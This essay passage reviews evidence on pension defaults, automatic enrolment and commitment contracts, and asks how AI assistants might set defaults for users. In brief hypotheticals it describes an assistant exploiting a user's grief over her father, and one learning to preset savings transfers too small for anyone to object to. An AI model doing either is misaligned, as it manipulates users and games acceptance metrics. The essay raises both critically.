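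A company can still profit from a contract when the penalty goes to charity. The Philippine bank that offered the smoking contract paid no interest, so it had free use of its clients' deposits for six months, but it earned nothing extra when a client failed the urine test. Under the non-domination view, a profit that rises with breaches is more worrying than a profit from running the service. The user should also control the terms, including the size of the penalty, and be able to appeal if the company wrongly records a breach.

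### Good governance and honest profit

Suppose a user-owned cooperative runs Ruth's assistant. It makes no profit, publishes its methods and lets members vote on them. The members find that mentioning a user's dead relatives reduces credit card debt, and they vote to allow it. The assistant then tells Ruth that her father would have hated to see her buy the coat. Nobody exploits her for money and someone is accountable for the policy, but the remark influences her through her grief just as it did before.

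Susser and colleagues explain why good intentions don't settle the matter. They imagine a manipulator who secretly gets someone to eat better and exercise. The person being manipulated is healthier, but he no longer understands why he acts as he does.

A defender of the non-domination view could answer that Ruth never controlled the remark, because having a vote isn't the same as having a setting she can change herself. Requiring such a setting improves the view, since she could then forbid any mention of her father. But she would have to foresee which subjects might be used against her, and most people don't list painful subjects when they set up an app. On the reasons view, the remark is a problem even if she didn't foresee it.

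A profit motive doesn't make an influence harmful either. A navigation company does well if its directions are good. An insurer may save money when its customers stay healthy, so their interests align much of the time. DellaVigna and Malmendier also find that companies should price activities such as exercise below what each session costs to provide. A gym that charges nothing per visit does this, which makes going easier for someone with present bias. In their model, present bias lowers people's welfare only if they are naive about it, so the same contract can help a customer who is aware of her present bias and exploit one who isn't.

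It seems more useful to look for the specific decisions where the company's interests and the user's diverge. A gym, for example, must decide whether to remind an absent member that she is still paying. The insurer might have to decide whether to raise a user's premium based on the record of how often she stands up.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want the law to require companies to put users' interests first in such decisions, as trustees and lawyers must already do for the people they serve. Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty in privacy law. Such a duty could forbid an assistant's maker to take an insurer's money for prompts that work against the user. Unlike consent, it would protect people who never read the terms.

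The duty might be hard to reconcile with how companies make money. Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to Balkin's proposal on the grounds that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users' interests when the company depends on advertising. A court could put the users first, but a business that depends on holding their attention might then have to change its whole business model. A narrower rule, that no commitment service may earn more when its users fail, would be easier to apply.

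Loyalty also leaves open which of the user's wishes the company should serve. Schrage's finance chief wants one thing when she writes her charter and another at 11pm, and an agent could sincerely claim to be loyal whichever wish it served. A loyal company might use the remark about Ruth's father if it believed that clearing her debts mattered more to her than avoiding an hour of guilt.

Enforcing the duty would require evidence of why an assistant gave a particular prompt. Jenkins and colleagues want records detailed enough to trace an agent's decisions, but they warn that such records can become a form of surveillance. For example, proving that the insurer was behind the prompt to stand up may require a log of the user's vital signs, which the insurer would want to see. Jenkins and colleagues suggest limiting who can read such logs and disclosing only what an investigation needs.

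## Do defaults give savers what they would choose?

A company loyal to its users would still have to find out what they want before choosing defaults for them. Employers that automatically enrol staff in pensions have faced this problem for decades, and their records show what employees did with a preset contribution rate, in some cases for years afterwards.

### The early results

The jump in participation from 37 to 86 percent comes from a 2001 study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, who compared people hired before and after a large American corporation began enrolling new employees automatically. Beshears and colleagues add that nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees still had both the preset contribution rate and the preset investments 3 to 15 months after they were hired.

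Other large employers had similar results. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points six months after hiring, but by only 31 to 34 points after three years. Matching contributions had a much smaller effect, and participation fell by just 8 points when one employer with automatic enrolment stopped offering them.

Automatic enrolment gets people into a pension plan, but often at a low contribution rate. Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow to raise that rate. Employees agree in advance to increase their contributions when they get a pay rise, so they give up nothing on the day they sign. In 2004 Thaler and Benartzi reported that people who signed up saved more year after year.

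Employers then made the idea a default, called auto-escalation, which typically raises an employee's contribution by 1 percent of pay each year unless she opts out. Employees no longer have to ask for the increases, and that request is what makes Save More Tomorrow acceptable on the self-binding view. Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler found in 2013 that take-up rose from about 25 to about 85 percent when escalation became the default. But Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, point out that, for all but one plan, the 85 percent counted people who had not opted out before their first increase was due. The data ended too early to show whether their contributions ever went up.

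By then the policy had spread. The US Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged both automatic enrolment and escalation. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires most new 401(k) plans to use both, with contributions starting at 3 to 10 percent of pay and rising by a percentage point a year to at least 10 percent. Ten states have passed laws requiring employers without a 401(k) plan to enrol their staff in individual retirement accounts. Italy, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland, Turkey and the United Kingdom have introduced automatic enrolment nationally.

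### What remains after five years

Most early studies measured contributions to the pensions of people who stayed with one employer. Choi and colleagues, several of whom had done that work, wanted to know how much money stays in the pension system when people change jobs. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, auto-escalation or both between 2003 and 2011. Each firm applied the policy only to new employees, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

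They converted each person's savings into the constant percentage of pay that would have produced the same balance by the time she left her job, assuming a 5 percent annual return. The balance includes the employer contributions she kept and excludes her withdrawals. Under the early method, which projects forward from the first year, the policies raised this rate by an average of 2.6 percent of income. With five years of data and all the losses included, the increase was 0.6 percent of income. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

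The table translates the averages for each policy into dollars a year on that salary. Each row adds one correction to the row above.

| Estimate | Automatic enrolment alone (4 firms) | Escalation added to existing enrolment (2 firms) | Both introduced together (3 firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year projected forward, assuming 85% accept escalation | n/a | $910 | $1,750 |
| Actual acceptance of escalation | $1,100 | $410 | $1,560 |
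| Five years of contributions | $920 | $330 | $1,205 |
| Minus employer contributions lost on leaving | $740 | $300 | $920 |
| Minus withdrawals | $310 | $115 | $405 |

Some of the early gain disappeared because employees who had to sign up for themselves raised their contributions faster than those enrolled by their employer. Most of the increases made through automatic escalation would have happened without it. Employees were also less passive than the early studies suggested. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

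Many people also refuse escalation. In a larger sample of 21 plans, 43 percent of employees accepted the first automatic increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. Some of the rest were already contributing at the highest rate escalation would have reached. Without these people, acceptance was 54, 48 and 39 percent. Acceptance of the first increase ranged from 14 percent at one firm to 87 percent at another.

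The investment company Vanguard, which administers many more plans, reports acceptance rates of 63 percent after one and two years and 60 percent after three. Choi and colleagues suggest that the employees in their study may have been more aware of the date of each increase. When they recalculated the effects with Vanguard's figures, escalation alone was worth about $435 a year on a $50,000 salary and the two policies together about $555, still much less than the early estimates.

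Employees who leave early also lose money that their employer has set aside for them. At four of the nine firms, anyone who left within three years forfeited all of the employer's matching contributions. Depending on the firm, between 43 and 90 percent of new employees left within five years.

For automatic enrolment alone, the largest loss comes from withdrawals. People leaving a job took 42 percent of their balances as cash instead of keeping the money in a retirement account. Those younger than 59½ usually pay a 10 percent penalty on this cash as well as income tax. Small accounts lost the largest share. At the time, an employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 and send the former employee a cheque without her consent, and over 90 percent of the money in such accounts left the pension system. Somebody who earns $50,000 and contributes 3 percent needs eight months to save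 $1,000 without an employer match. If she left sooner and did nothing, her employer could, again by default, pay out the money that automatic enrolment had put into her pension.

A new job also tends to reset the contribution rate. In PLANSPONSOR's *Are Auto Features Falling Short of Expectations?*, Laibson, one of the study's co-authors, describes an employee whose rate starts at 3 percent and automatically rises to 6. If she changes employers, she will probably start at 3 percent again. He still thinks the automatic features benefit workers overall.

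Nine firms are a small sample, and across the four that introduced only automatic enrolment, the estimated gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.4 percent of income. The 0.6 percent average also assumes that people behave the same way in every later job. But Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern at one large firm over eight years. In *Potential vs. Realized Savings Under Automatic Enrollment*, they calculate that automatic enrolment could have added 7 percent of starting pay to employees' retirement balances, but withdrawals and unpaid loans offset about 40 percent of this. For someone who started on $50,000, the remaining gain is $2,000 to $2,500 after eight years.

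### The effect over a lifetime

Automatic enrolment is too new for anyone to have followed a 25-year-old from enrolment to retirement, so economists use models to estimate its lifetime effect. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) draws on data from more than 100 American plans and a representative panel of British workers. It finds that the gains in savings are large after 12 months but modest after 36, although automatic enrolment still makes savings considerably less unequal.

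Choukhmane's 2019 draft covers 34 plans in which the default contribution was 3 percent of pay and the employer added 50 cents for each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 percent of pay. After a year, the median employee who had to sign up had contributed nothing, while the median automatically enrolled employee had contributed about 3 percent of a year's pay. After three years, the median employee who had to sign up had caught up in total contributions, but at the 25th percentile the automatically enrolled employees were still ahead.

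Employees who delay saving lose less money than it seems, because they can catch up later. On a salary of $50,000, an employee who contributes 3 percent for two years puts in $3,000 and receives $1,500 from her employer. If she contributes nothing in the first year and 6 percent in the second, both totals are the same. A fairly small deterrent can therefore explain why she postpones the form. Choukhmane estimates it at about $250 for each change of rate, whereas some earlier models, which ignored catching up, required thousands of dollars. This is an as-if cost of the kind Goldin and Reck describe, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the $250 is a real burden.

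Some people offset the saving from automatic enrolment by saving less in their next job. British workers whose last employer had enrolled them automatically were 13 percentage points less likely to join a new employer's plan if they had to sign up for it. They joined at the usual rate if the new employer enrolled them too. They may have needed to save less because they had already saved more. Choukhmane's *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* considers another explanation, that some were waiting for the new employer to enrol them, which the law would soon require.

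The 2019 model predicts that automatic enrolment makes almost no difference to most people's wealth at retirement, but raises it for those with the lowest lifetime earnings. For them, $250 is a larger share of income, so they are less likely to change their rate.

Whether this makes people better off depends on whose patience counts. In the model, opt-in enrolment is better if the policymaker accepts employees' own preferences between spending now and later, because tax breaks and employer matches already lead them to save more than they otherwise would. Automatic enrolment is better if the policymaker is more patient than the employees or gives extra weight to people on low incomes. This is a problem for the argument that automatic enrolment makes employees better off by their own judgement. A defender can answer that the model's estimates of patience are based largely on what employees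 do, and that present bias may make them act less patiently than they would like.

*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) likewise finds that the best default depends on why people stay with it. One reason it considers is anchoring, in which the preset rate shifts people's idea of how much to save.

### Where the extra savings come from

If Ruth's employer puts $240 a month into her pension and she borrows $240 more a month on her credit card, her pension grows but she may be worse off. Beshears and colleagues looked for such borrowing among new civilian employees of the US Army, after it began enrolling them automatically with a 3 percent default contribution. They linked the employees' pension records to their credit files. Four years after hiring, automatic enrolment had raised total contributions by 4.1 percent of a year's pay. They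 found no significant change in credit scores or in most kinds of debt.

The British study was larger and had a better design, because the government randomly assigned the dates when small employers had to start enrolling staff. Each month of automatic enrolment added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension and £7 to debts such as credit cards and personal loans, so borrowing offset about a fifth of the new savings. The Army study's smaller sample could not rule out an effect of that size, so the two results are compatible. Despite the extra borrowing, employees failed to repay loans slightly less often, and their average credit score rose a little. They also became more likely to have a mortgage, which adds both a debt and a home.

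Britain later raised the minimum pension contribution, including the employer's share, from 2 percent of salary to 5 percent in 2018 and 8 percent in 2019. Choukhmane and Palmer (2025), in *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare*, used customers' account data from a large financial institution to study the effects. For every £1 fall in take-home pay, people cut their spending by 34p. The other 66p came from lower bank balances and higher credit card debt. Customers with plenty of money in the bank mostly shifted it into their pensions, while those with little cut back on spending such as restaurants and leisure.

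The people whose total saving rose most were therefore the ones with least to spare. This could be a success if they had been saving too little. Choukhmane and Palmer estimate that about half of their sample had present bias without realizing it, and that the British reform helped these people most. They infer the bias partly from customers who paid into a pension for years while carrying credit card debt. Their model can't explain this behavior over six years if people's preferences are consistent over time. But a customer who gives up restaurant meals to fund a pension she never chose has lost something she valued, and the bank's records don't show whether she minds.

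A British employee also can't easily refuse, because if she leaves the scheme she loses her employer's contribution, which since 2019 has been at least 3 percent of salary, or £900 a year on £30,000. She can't keep it by contributing less than the minimum either, because the scheme doesn't allow that. The low British opt-out rate is therefore weaker evidence that employees agree with the default than it would be if they could leave without losing money.

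### Savers at the wrong rate

The clearest evidence that many people stay at rates they didn't choose comes from an employer that raised its default contribution rate from 3 to 6 percent. Beshears and colleagues compared employees with 15 to 24 months of tenure. Under the 3 percent default, 28 percent of employees contributed 3 percent and 24 percent contributed 6 percent. Under the 6 percent default, 4 percent contributed 3 percent and 49 percent contributed 6 percent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a quarter of employees contributed 3 or 6 percent depending only on which rate was the default.

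At least one of those defaults must have been wrong for people who had a settled view of how much to save. The 3 percent default was probably worse for many of them, because 6 percent was the smallest contribution that earned the full employer match. If the employer had added 50 cents per dollar, an employee earning $50,000 who stayed at 3 percent would have missed $750 a year in matching money.

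A low default can hold back people who would have saved more without one. In an appendix, Choukhmane ranks employees hired before and after automatic enrolment by contribution rate, then compares those at the same rank. In plans with a 3 percent default that rose over time, employees who had to sign up contributed more than those enrolled automatically at 42 percent of the ranks in the first year and 56 percent in the third. With a 6 percent default, the figures were 25 and 37 percent. These comparisons don't identify which people the default held back, because nobody can observe the same employee under both systems. But Choi and colleagues found signs of the same effect at a firm whose staff had saved a lot before it introduced a 5 percent default. Average contributions with and without the default soon became almost equal, although participation rose.

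Raising the default also leads some employees to save less. When American plans raised it by three percentage points, for instance from 3 to 6 percent, the change led about 1.7 percent of employees to drop out of saving and another 3.4 percent to contribute at a positive rate below the old default. Somebody who would like to save 1 percent may accept a default of 3 percent but fill in the form to avoid 6. Choukhmane sees this as evidence against anchoring, since people who took the default as a guide would move towards the new number. It also shows that some employees who seem passive are comparing the default with what they want and staying because it is close enough.

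Others may be unable to afford any contribution. OregonSaves, a state programme, enrols workers whose employers offer no pension. According to *Auto-Enrollment Retirement Plans for the People* (2021), their estimated average take-home pay was $2,365 a month, and the reason they most often gave for opting out was "I can't afford to save at this time." The second most common was that they already had a retirement plan.

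Young graduates may have a different reason to delay saving. Scott, Shoven and colleagues, in *Is Automatic Enrollment Consistent with a Life Cycle Model?*, calculate that a college-educated worker who expects her pay to rise substantially should save nothing for retirement until her late thirties or early forties. Because she will earn more later, it makes sense to spend more of her income while she is young. Workers with flat wages should start much sooner. The calculation assumes that she will start saving then, but someone with present bias may not.

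### Control or a poor match?

If employees who have to sign up end the third year with the same savings as those enrolled automatically, automatic enrolment may have given the typical employee roughly what she would have chosen, only sooner. But to catch up, the employees who had to sign up must have saved more in the later years than those enrolled automatically. Some automatically enrolled employees may have stayed at 3 percent when they would rather have moved to 6. The lasting gains went to people who might never have signed up at all, and their wishes are the hardest to establish.

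Opt-outs are just as ambiguous. Suppose two employees both cut their contributions from 6 to 2 percent after 14 months. One was happy with 6 percent until her rent went up. The other wanted 2 percent from the start but took 14 months to fill in the form. Their pension records are identical, even though the first kept control of her savings and the second spent more than a year contributing more than she wanted.

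An employer could tell these explanations apart by showing new employees the figures, asking what rate they want, and recording their answers. If people later move towards their original answers, the default was probably wrong from the start. If they change their rate after events such as a rent increase or a new baby, their circumstances have probably changed. The employer could also send a randomly chosen half of the staff a short calculation and a question they can answer with one tap. If many more people in that half changed their rate than in the other, this would show that effort or procrastination had been keeping people at the default. The message should include the calculation because reminders alone achieved little in the Afghan experiment.

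*Nudging Policies and Retirement Saving* (2025), a study of accounts like Oregon's, finds evidence that at least some passive savers choose to be passive given their circumstances, rather than being passive by nature. It also finds that some people keep their balances after leaving the job, when they could spend them. *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?*, by Goda, Levy and colleagues, links pension records to surveys of people's present bias and financial knowledge. It finds that different traits predict who follows the default under each system, so a passive employee at a firm with automatic enrolment may be quite unlike one at an opt-in firm who never signed up. Adding people's stated wishes to such data would show whether patient, well-informed employees stay with the default because they agree with it.

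Cashing out raises a similar question. Suppose two people each leave a job with $3,000 in their pension, and each would pay 12 percent income tax whether they withdrew it now or in retirement. If they cash out now, they also pay a 10 percent penalty and keep $2,340. If they leave the money alone, it will be worth $2,640 to each of them in retirement, assuming that investment returns just make up for the wait.

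- One has a β of 0.8, so the later sum feels like 0.8 × $2,640 = $2,112. She takes the cash and would probably regret it.
- The other has no present bias, but she won't be paid for six weeks, and the cash would save her $400 in overdraft and late-rent charges. Today's $2,340 is therefore worth $2,740 to her, and she is right to take it.

Munnell, in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, emphasizes the second kind of case, arguing that a smaller retirement balance overstates the harm to employees because a few thousand dollars may be welcome support between jobs. Choi and colleagues cite a model of the first kind, in which automatic enrolment raises savings at first because people are present-biased, but the same bias then leads them to spend the money as soon as they can. Both accounts are plausible, and we can't tell from the 42 percent figure alone which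 is right.

Bank records would help, because they show whether a person had other savings, how long she went without pay and what she did with the money. Employers could also ask employees, well before they leave, what they would want done with their balance. Someone who asks to keep it in a pension, but then moves straight to a better-paid job and spends it, seems to show present bias. Researchers would have to leave out balances that the employer cashed out without asking, since these don't show what the employee wanted. An employer could also move small balances to the employee's next pension by default and count how many people ask for the cash.

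### Judging an assistant's defaults

If an assistant presets a monthly transfer into its user's pension, the fact that most users still have it after a month does not show that the default is a success. The 85 percent acceptance figure has the same problem, because it was counted before the first increase had arrived. At the employer that moved its default from 3 to 6 percent, about 95 percent of new employees were in the plan by the second month under either default. By this test the two rates were equally good, even though a quarter of the workforce ended up at whichever one the employer had preset.

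An assistant that learns from which defaults users accept could make matters worse. Because higher default savings rates lead a few more people to opt out, it might learn to preset transfers so small that nobody bothers to object.

A better test is to ask a random sample of users to choose a rate with the figures in front of them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users keep a 6 percent default for a month, but only half of the sample choose 6 percent when asked. If the sample is representative, at least 400 of the 900 are saving at a rate they wouldn't have picked. The makers could then ask everybody, or use the sample's answers to set different defaults for different users.

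The assistant should also look beyond the pension. If it can see Ruth's other accounts, it can notice that her card balance rises whenever her pension does and ask whether she wants to continue. Laibson wants a database that would show new employers what people contributed at their last job, but an assistant could remember that Ruth had reached 6 percent and offer to restore that rate when she changes jobs. It shouldn't measure its success only by how much she saves, because it would then have a reason to talk her out of using the money in a month without pay.

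A default tailored to one person is only as good as the advice behind it. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had a representative sample of people write requests for advice on spending and investing, gave the requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulated the lifetime effects of following its answers. The advice would have brought people's behavior closer in line with economic theory, including through larger savings buffers. But the share it told them to put in stocks differed between men and women. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in the requests men and women wrote, and the rest from gender labels on otherwise identical requests. If an assistant turned this advice into defaults, a man and a woman with the same finances and the same question could end up with different investments, and both might keep them for years because neither would see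 the other's default.

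## Can people choose commitments that serve them?

With a commitment device, the user chooses the goal and the penalty herself. To choose well, she has to predict how she will behave once the penalty applies, and many people predict this badly. Commitment devices therefore may not avoid the guesswork involved in setting a default.

### How large a penalty does she need?

Suppose a gym visit costs Ruth $9 worth of effort today and brings her $10 worth of better health later. Her β is 0.55, but she believes it is 0.84. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, estimated both β values as averages for members of an American gym.

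The visit is worth $1 to Ruth overall. When the time comes, however, the later benefit feels like only 0.55 × $10 = $5.50, so she stays at home. A penalty for staying at home must be at least $9 − $5.50 = $3.50 to get her to go. But she expects the benefit to feel like 0.84 × $10 = $8.40, so she thinks 60 cents will be enough.

- If she signs a contract with a $1 penalty, she stays at home and pays. She is $1 worse off than she would be with no contract.
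- If she signs a contract with a $4 penalty, she goes to the gym and gains $1.

This counts the later benefit at its full $10, as Ruth does when she signs the contract. Even by this measure, a larger penalty isn't always better. On some days a visit costs her $15, perhaps because she is ill or has to work late. She is right to stay at home on those days, but she still owes the $4. If this happens on one day in ten, she gains $1 nine times and loses $4 once, which leaves her $5 ahead. If it happens on two days in ten, she gains $8 and loses $8. If more than 20 percent of days are this hard, the contract leaves her worse off on average.

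Someone with Ruth's β who knew she needed a $3.50 penalty would therefore refuse the contract if more than two days in nine were hard. Ruth would sign a 60-cent contract even if half the days were hard, because she expects it to be cheap and effective. She would then pay 60 cents every time. But if she thought her β was above 0.9, she would expect to go even without a penalty and wouldn't sign.

People can also underestimate their self-control. *Too much commitment?* (Ek and Samahita, 2023) explores whether people pay for commitment they don't need. A woman whose β is 0.95 would go to the gym anyway on ordinary days, since the benefit feels like $9.50. If she thinks her self-control is as weak as Ruth's and signs the $4 contract, she gains nothing on ordinary days and pays $4 on hard ones.

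An emergency exit would solve this problem if it cancelled the penalty on every hard day and no others. Ruth would gain $1 on each ordinary day and lose nothing on hard ones, so even frequent hard days would be no reason to refuse the contract. But somebody has to tell the two kinds of day apart. If Ruth can declare an emergency herself, she will declare one on ordinary days too, because going to the gym never feels worth the effort at the time.

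The exit has to depend on evidence, such as a doctor's note. Making it a nuisance to use doesn't help. If claiming it takes $2 worth of paperwork, Ruth in effect has a contract with a $2 penalty, which is too weak. With her permission, an assistant could check her calendar for evidence that she really had to work late.

### A savings trial in the Philippines

John tested a contract of this kind with 913 people in low- and middle-income areas near two branches of a bank on Mindanao. The bank's marketers helped people plan for a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs, and offered them an ordinary savings account with 100 pesos already in it. They then offered a random half of the sample an account that made the plan binding. The client chose a goal, a date and weekly or fortnightly instalments. She also chose a penalty of at least 150 pesos, or 250 for larger goals, which she would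 pay to charity if she fell three instalments behind.

Twenty-seven percent of people who received the offer accepted it. By the dates people had set for their goals, the offer had raised savings at the bank by an average of 429 pesos across everyone who received it, including those who turned it down. This was a large effect, given that people without a binding account saved an average of 27 pesos. People who received the offer were also about 12 percentage points more likely to have bought what they were saving for.

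Yet 55 percent of those who opened the account broke the contract and paid a penalty of about a day's wage. The average gain came from the other 45 percent, who completed their plans and saved between 950 and 7,150 pesos each. The contract probably helped many of them, since only one of 582 people who had just an ordinary account reached her goal. But the people who signed may already have been keener savers.

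Bad luck doesn't explain most of the breaches. Emergencies would have caused breaches throughout the savings period, but 35 of the 63 clients who breached never made another deposit after opening the account, and another eight made only one. People in the sample reported emergencies at a rate of about 2.8 percent a week, which is too low to account for so many early failures. Nobody used the contract's emergency exit, which covered medical emergencies, deaths in the family, natural disasters and moves out of the area. Some clients may have forgotten about it or decided that a day's wage wasn't worth the trouble, but it is hard to believe that all 63 did.

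John's explanation is that most clients chose penalties that were too weak, as Ruth does when she signs for $1. Eighty percent chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John also tried to measure how well people knew their own bias, by asking how they would ideally spread ten restaurant vouchers over two years and how many they would be tempted to use in the first year. Among people with present bias, those who reported strong temptation were less likely to sign, but those of them who did sign tended to choose larger penalties. Both results fit the model, but only about a sixth of the sample showed present bias, so the result on penalties comes from few people.

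The bank offered another quarter of the sample an account that locked their savings until a date they chose or until they had saved an amount they chose. This account was more popular, and 42 percent took it up, but 79 percent of those clients never made a deposit after the first. Of the 39 who chose a target amount, two reached it. The others couldn't withdraw their savings without completing the plan, and the bank would start charging them fees after two years without a deposit.

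### Could the provider set a better penalty?

Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* considers whether designers of such products should require larger penalties. This could work for Ruth. If the smallest penalty on offer were $4, she would sign only if fewer than one day in five was hard, and she would then go to the gym on ordinary days as she expected, even though she misjudges her own β.

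A $2 minimum, however, would be worse for her than a $1 minimum, because she would still stay at home and pay twice as much. And $4 is too little for somebody with a β of 0.4, who needs a penalty of at least $5. So the designer must know a lot about each customer, and a larger penalty takes more from the people who fail anyway.

Providers could also assess applicants and turn away those who seem likely to fail. Innovations for Poverty Action objects that this is paternalistic and requires confidence that the provider knows people better than they know themselves. A gentler version would show applicants how people with similar records had done and let them decide. John's model suggests that this would deter some people who would otherwise sign a contract that is too weak.

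### How often people follow through

The Philippine results are not unusual. The table shows a selection of the take-up and follow-through rates that John collected from other studies. Follow-through is the share of people who accepted the device that did what they had committed to.

| Commitment | Take-up | Follow-through | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking savings until they reach a target amount | 28% for the account, which also offered a lock by date | 10% within a year | Savings stay locked |
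| Betting on one's own weight loss | Not known | 20% | The stake, $143 on average |
| Quitting smoking for six months | 11% | 34% | All the money in the account |
| Paying in advance for visits to a doctor about high blood pressure | 14% | 34% made at least one visit | The price of missed visits |
| Saving in instalments (John's trial) | 27% | 45% | A day's wage |
| Never going 14 days without using the company gym | 12% | 63% | The stake, $58 on average |
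| Staying sober | 49% if free, 32% if it cost money | 63% | 30 to 60 rupees a day |
| Meeting a daily target for data entry | 36% | 97% | Half the day's pay |

A device that removes the tempting option avoids this problem, because the person can't break the commitment. PsyPost's *Precommitment can lead to healthier food choices under stress, study finds* describes an experiment in which participants could remove the less healthy of two foods from a later menu. But someone who removes an option by mistake can't get it back by paying a penalty.

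A low rate of follow-through doesn't prove that a contract harms people. Giné and colleagues, for example, found that smokers offered the smoking contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the nicotine test after six months than smokers who were not offered it. The difference remained in surprise tests at twelve months, half a year after the contract had ended.

The three-point increase is an average across all the smokers offered the contract, and only 11 percent of them signed. If the offer made no difference to the rest, signing raised a smoker's chance of passing by about 3 ÷ 0.11 = 27 percentage points. The 66 percent of signers who failed lost 277 pesos on average, so the expected loss from signing was 0.66 × 277, or about 183 pesos. On those figures, signing was worthwhile for anyone who valued quitting at more than about 680 pesos, then about $14. Giné and colleagues disclose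 that Karlan was president of stickK and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board, but the comparison with smokers who received no offer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the product.

The savings contract is harder to defend this way. A person who quits smoking gains far more than the few dollars she staked, but a person who saves 1,000 pesos has mainly moved her own money from one month to another. Clients who stopped after the opening deposit paid the penalty without gaining the savings.

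### Commitments that worked

Commitments have also had lasting effects on exercise. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, in *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, studied workers at a large American company that paid them to use its gym. The payments increased gym use while they lasted but had modest effects at best in the long run. But among workers who could also sign a commitment contract, the change in gym use persisted for at least a year after the payments ended. The contract required only one visit every two weeks.

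The data-entry workers whom Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan studied in India had by far the best follow-through in the table, though they needed a large penalty to achieve it. A worker could choose a daily target, and if she missed it, she earned only half the usual rate for her work that day. Innovations for Poverty Action suggests that workers chose targets they could normally meet and used them to stop themselves going home early. Commitments may be better at protecting a standard a person already meets on most days than at pushing her towards a new one. The gym pledge also fits this idea, but the studies differ in too many other ways for the table to prove it.

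The workers could also learn whether the contract suited them. Carrera and colleagues point out that workers who showed signs of present bias became more likely than others to choose the contract only after repeated experience with it. Their first choices seem to have been partly mistaken. A worker who tries a one-day target and dislikes it loses at most half a day's pay and can choose differently the next day.

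Frank Schilbach's study of alcohol provides some of the best evidence that people want such help. He let drinkers choose between unconditional payments and payments they would receive only if they passed an alcohol test. About half chose the conditional payments when the amounts were equal, and 32 percent still did when it meant giving up money. People have less reason to make that choice just to please a researcher when it costs them money. John counts the conditional payments among the devices that reduced heavy daytime drinking.

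Partial success can also be worthwhile. In *Healthier by Precommitment*, households already received a 25 percent discount on healthy groceries, and 36 percent agreed to lose it in any month when they didn't raise the healthy share of their shopping by 5 percentage points. Those who agreed raised it by 3.5 points on average, so their shopping became healthier overall even though some must have missed the target and lost discounts.

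### Committing to go more and to go less

Carrera and colleagues suspected that people accept many commitment contracts by mistake. They surveyed 1,248 gym members and recorded their visits over the next four weeks. In one question, members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym on at least 12 days. The conditional offer could never pay more, so it made sense only as a way for members to make themselves go. Forty-nine percent chose it, compared with 64 percent when the target was 8 days and 32 percent when it was 16.

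The researchers gave some members the 12-day offer at random. It led those who had wanted it to go about 3.5 more times and those who hadn't to go about 4 more times, so choosing the contract was no sign that a member would respond to it especially well. Of the members who took up the contract, 35 percent missed the target.

The survey also offered members $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, depending on the threshold. A few people may want to go to the gym less. But nearly half of those who took a contract to go more also took the contract to go less at the same threshold, and no plan for self-control can explain both choices.

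They don't seem to have misread the question. Members who expected to make frequent visits thought they were more likely to succeed with a contract to go more and less likely to succeed with a contract to go less. Only 3.5 percent failed an attention check. Carrera and colleagues think people find such contracts hard to value, feel some pressure to say yes, or assume a contract must be worthwhile if researchers are offering it.

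Even random mistakes can make a contract look more popular than it is. Suppose 5 people in 100 want one, and everybody has a 10 percent chance of ticking the wrong box. On average, 9.5 of the 95 who don't want it will tick yes, along with 4.5 of the 5 who do, so 14 percent accept a contract that only 5 percent want. The members were also staking the researchers' $80, and take-up is usually lower when people risk their own money.

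Carrera and colleagues therefore used another measure of whether people wanted help. If a member expects to visit 13 times, a bonus of $1 a visit should be worth about $13 to her. If she would pay more than that, she presumably values the push the bonus gives her. On average, members expected to make 12.9 visits with a $1 bonus but valued the bonus at $18.30. A more cautious estimate, which leaves out the first dollar of the bonus in case people were just being agreeable, still suggests they would pay $1.78 for each extra visit they got themselves to make.

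### What people choose when they know their record

Without any bonus, gym members predicted they would make 11.5 visits in four weeks but made 7.2. Carrera and colleagues showed some members a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week, then asked them about contracts.

The information made members' forecasts more realistic. On average, they seemed to believe their β was 0.78, down from 0.86. The information also roughly tripled the value they placed on being pushed, from $0.66 to about $2 for each extra dollar of bonus, yet fewer of them took contracts to go more. They wanted more help but were less willing to risk a penalty, as Ruth would be if she learned that 60 cents wasn't enough. People can therefore refuse a commitment because they realize they might not keep it.

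Carrera and colleagues estimate that members who accepted the contract lost, on average, the equivalent of $7.91 with the 8-day target, $18.69 with the 12-day target and $10.51 with the 16-day target. These estimates come from a model of how members value exercise, effort and money, and they would change if the model undervalued exercise. In the same model, offering everyone a bonus for each visit raises attendance by the same amount far more efficiently. One likely reason is that an all-or-nothing target stops motivating members once they can no longer meet it. A member who has gone on 5 days and has only 6 left can't reach 12, so the contract gives her no reason to go again, but a bonus would.

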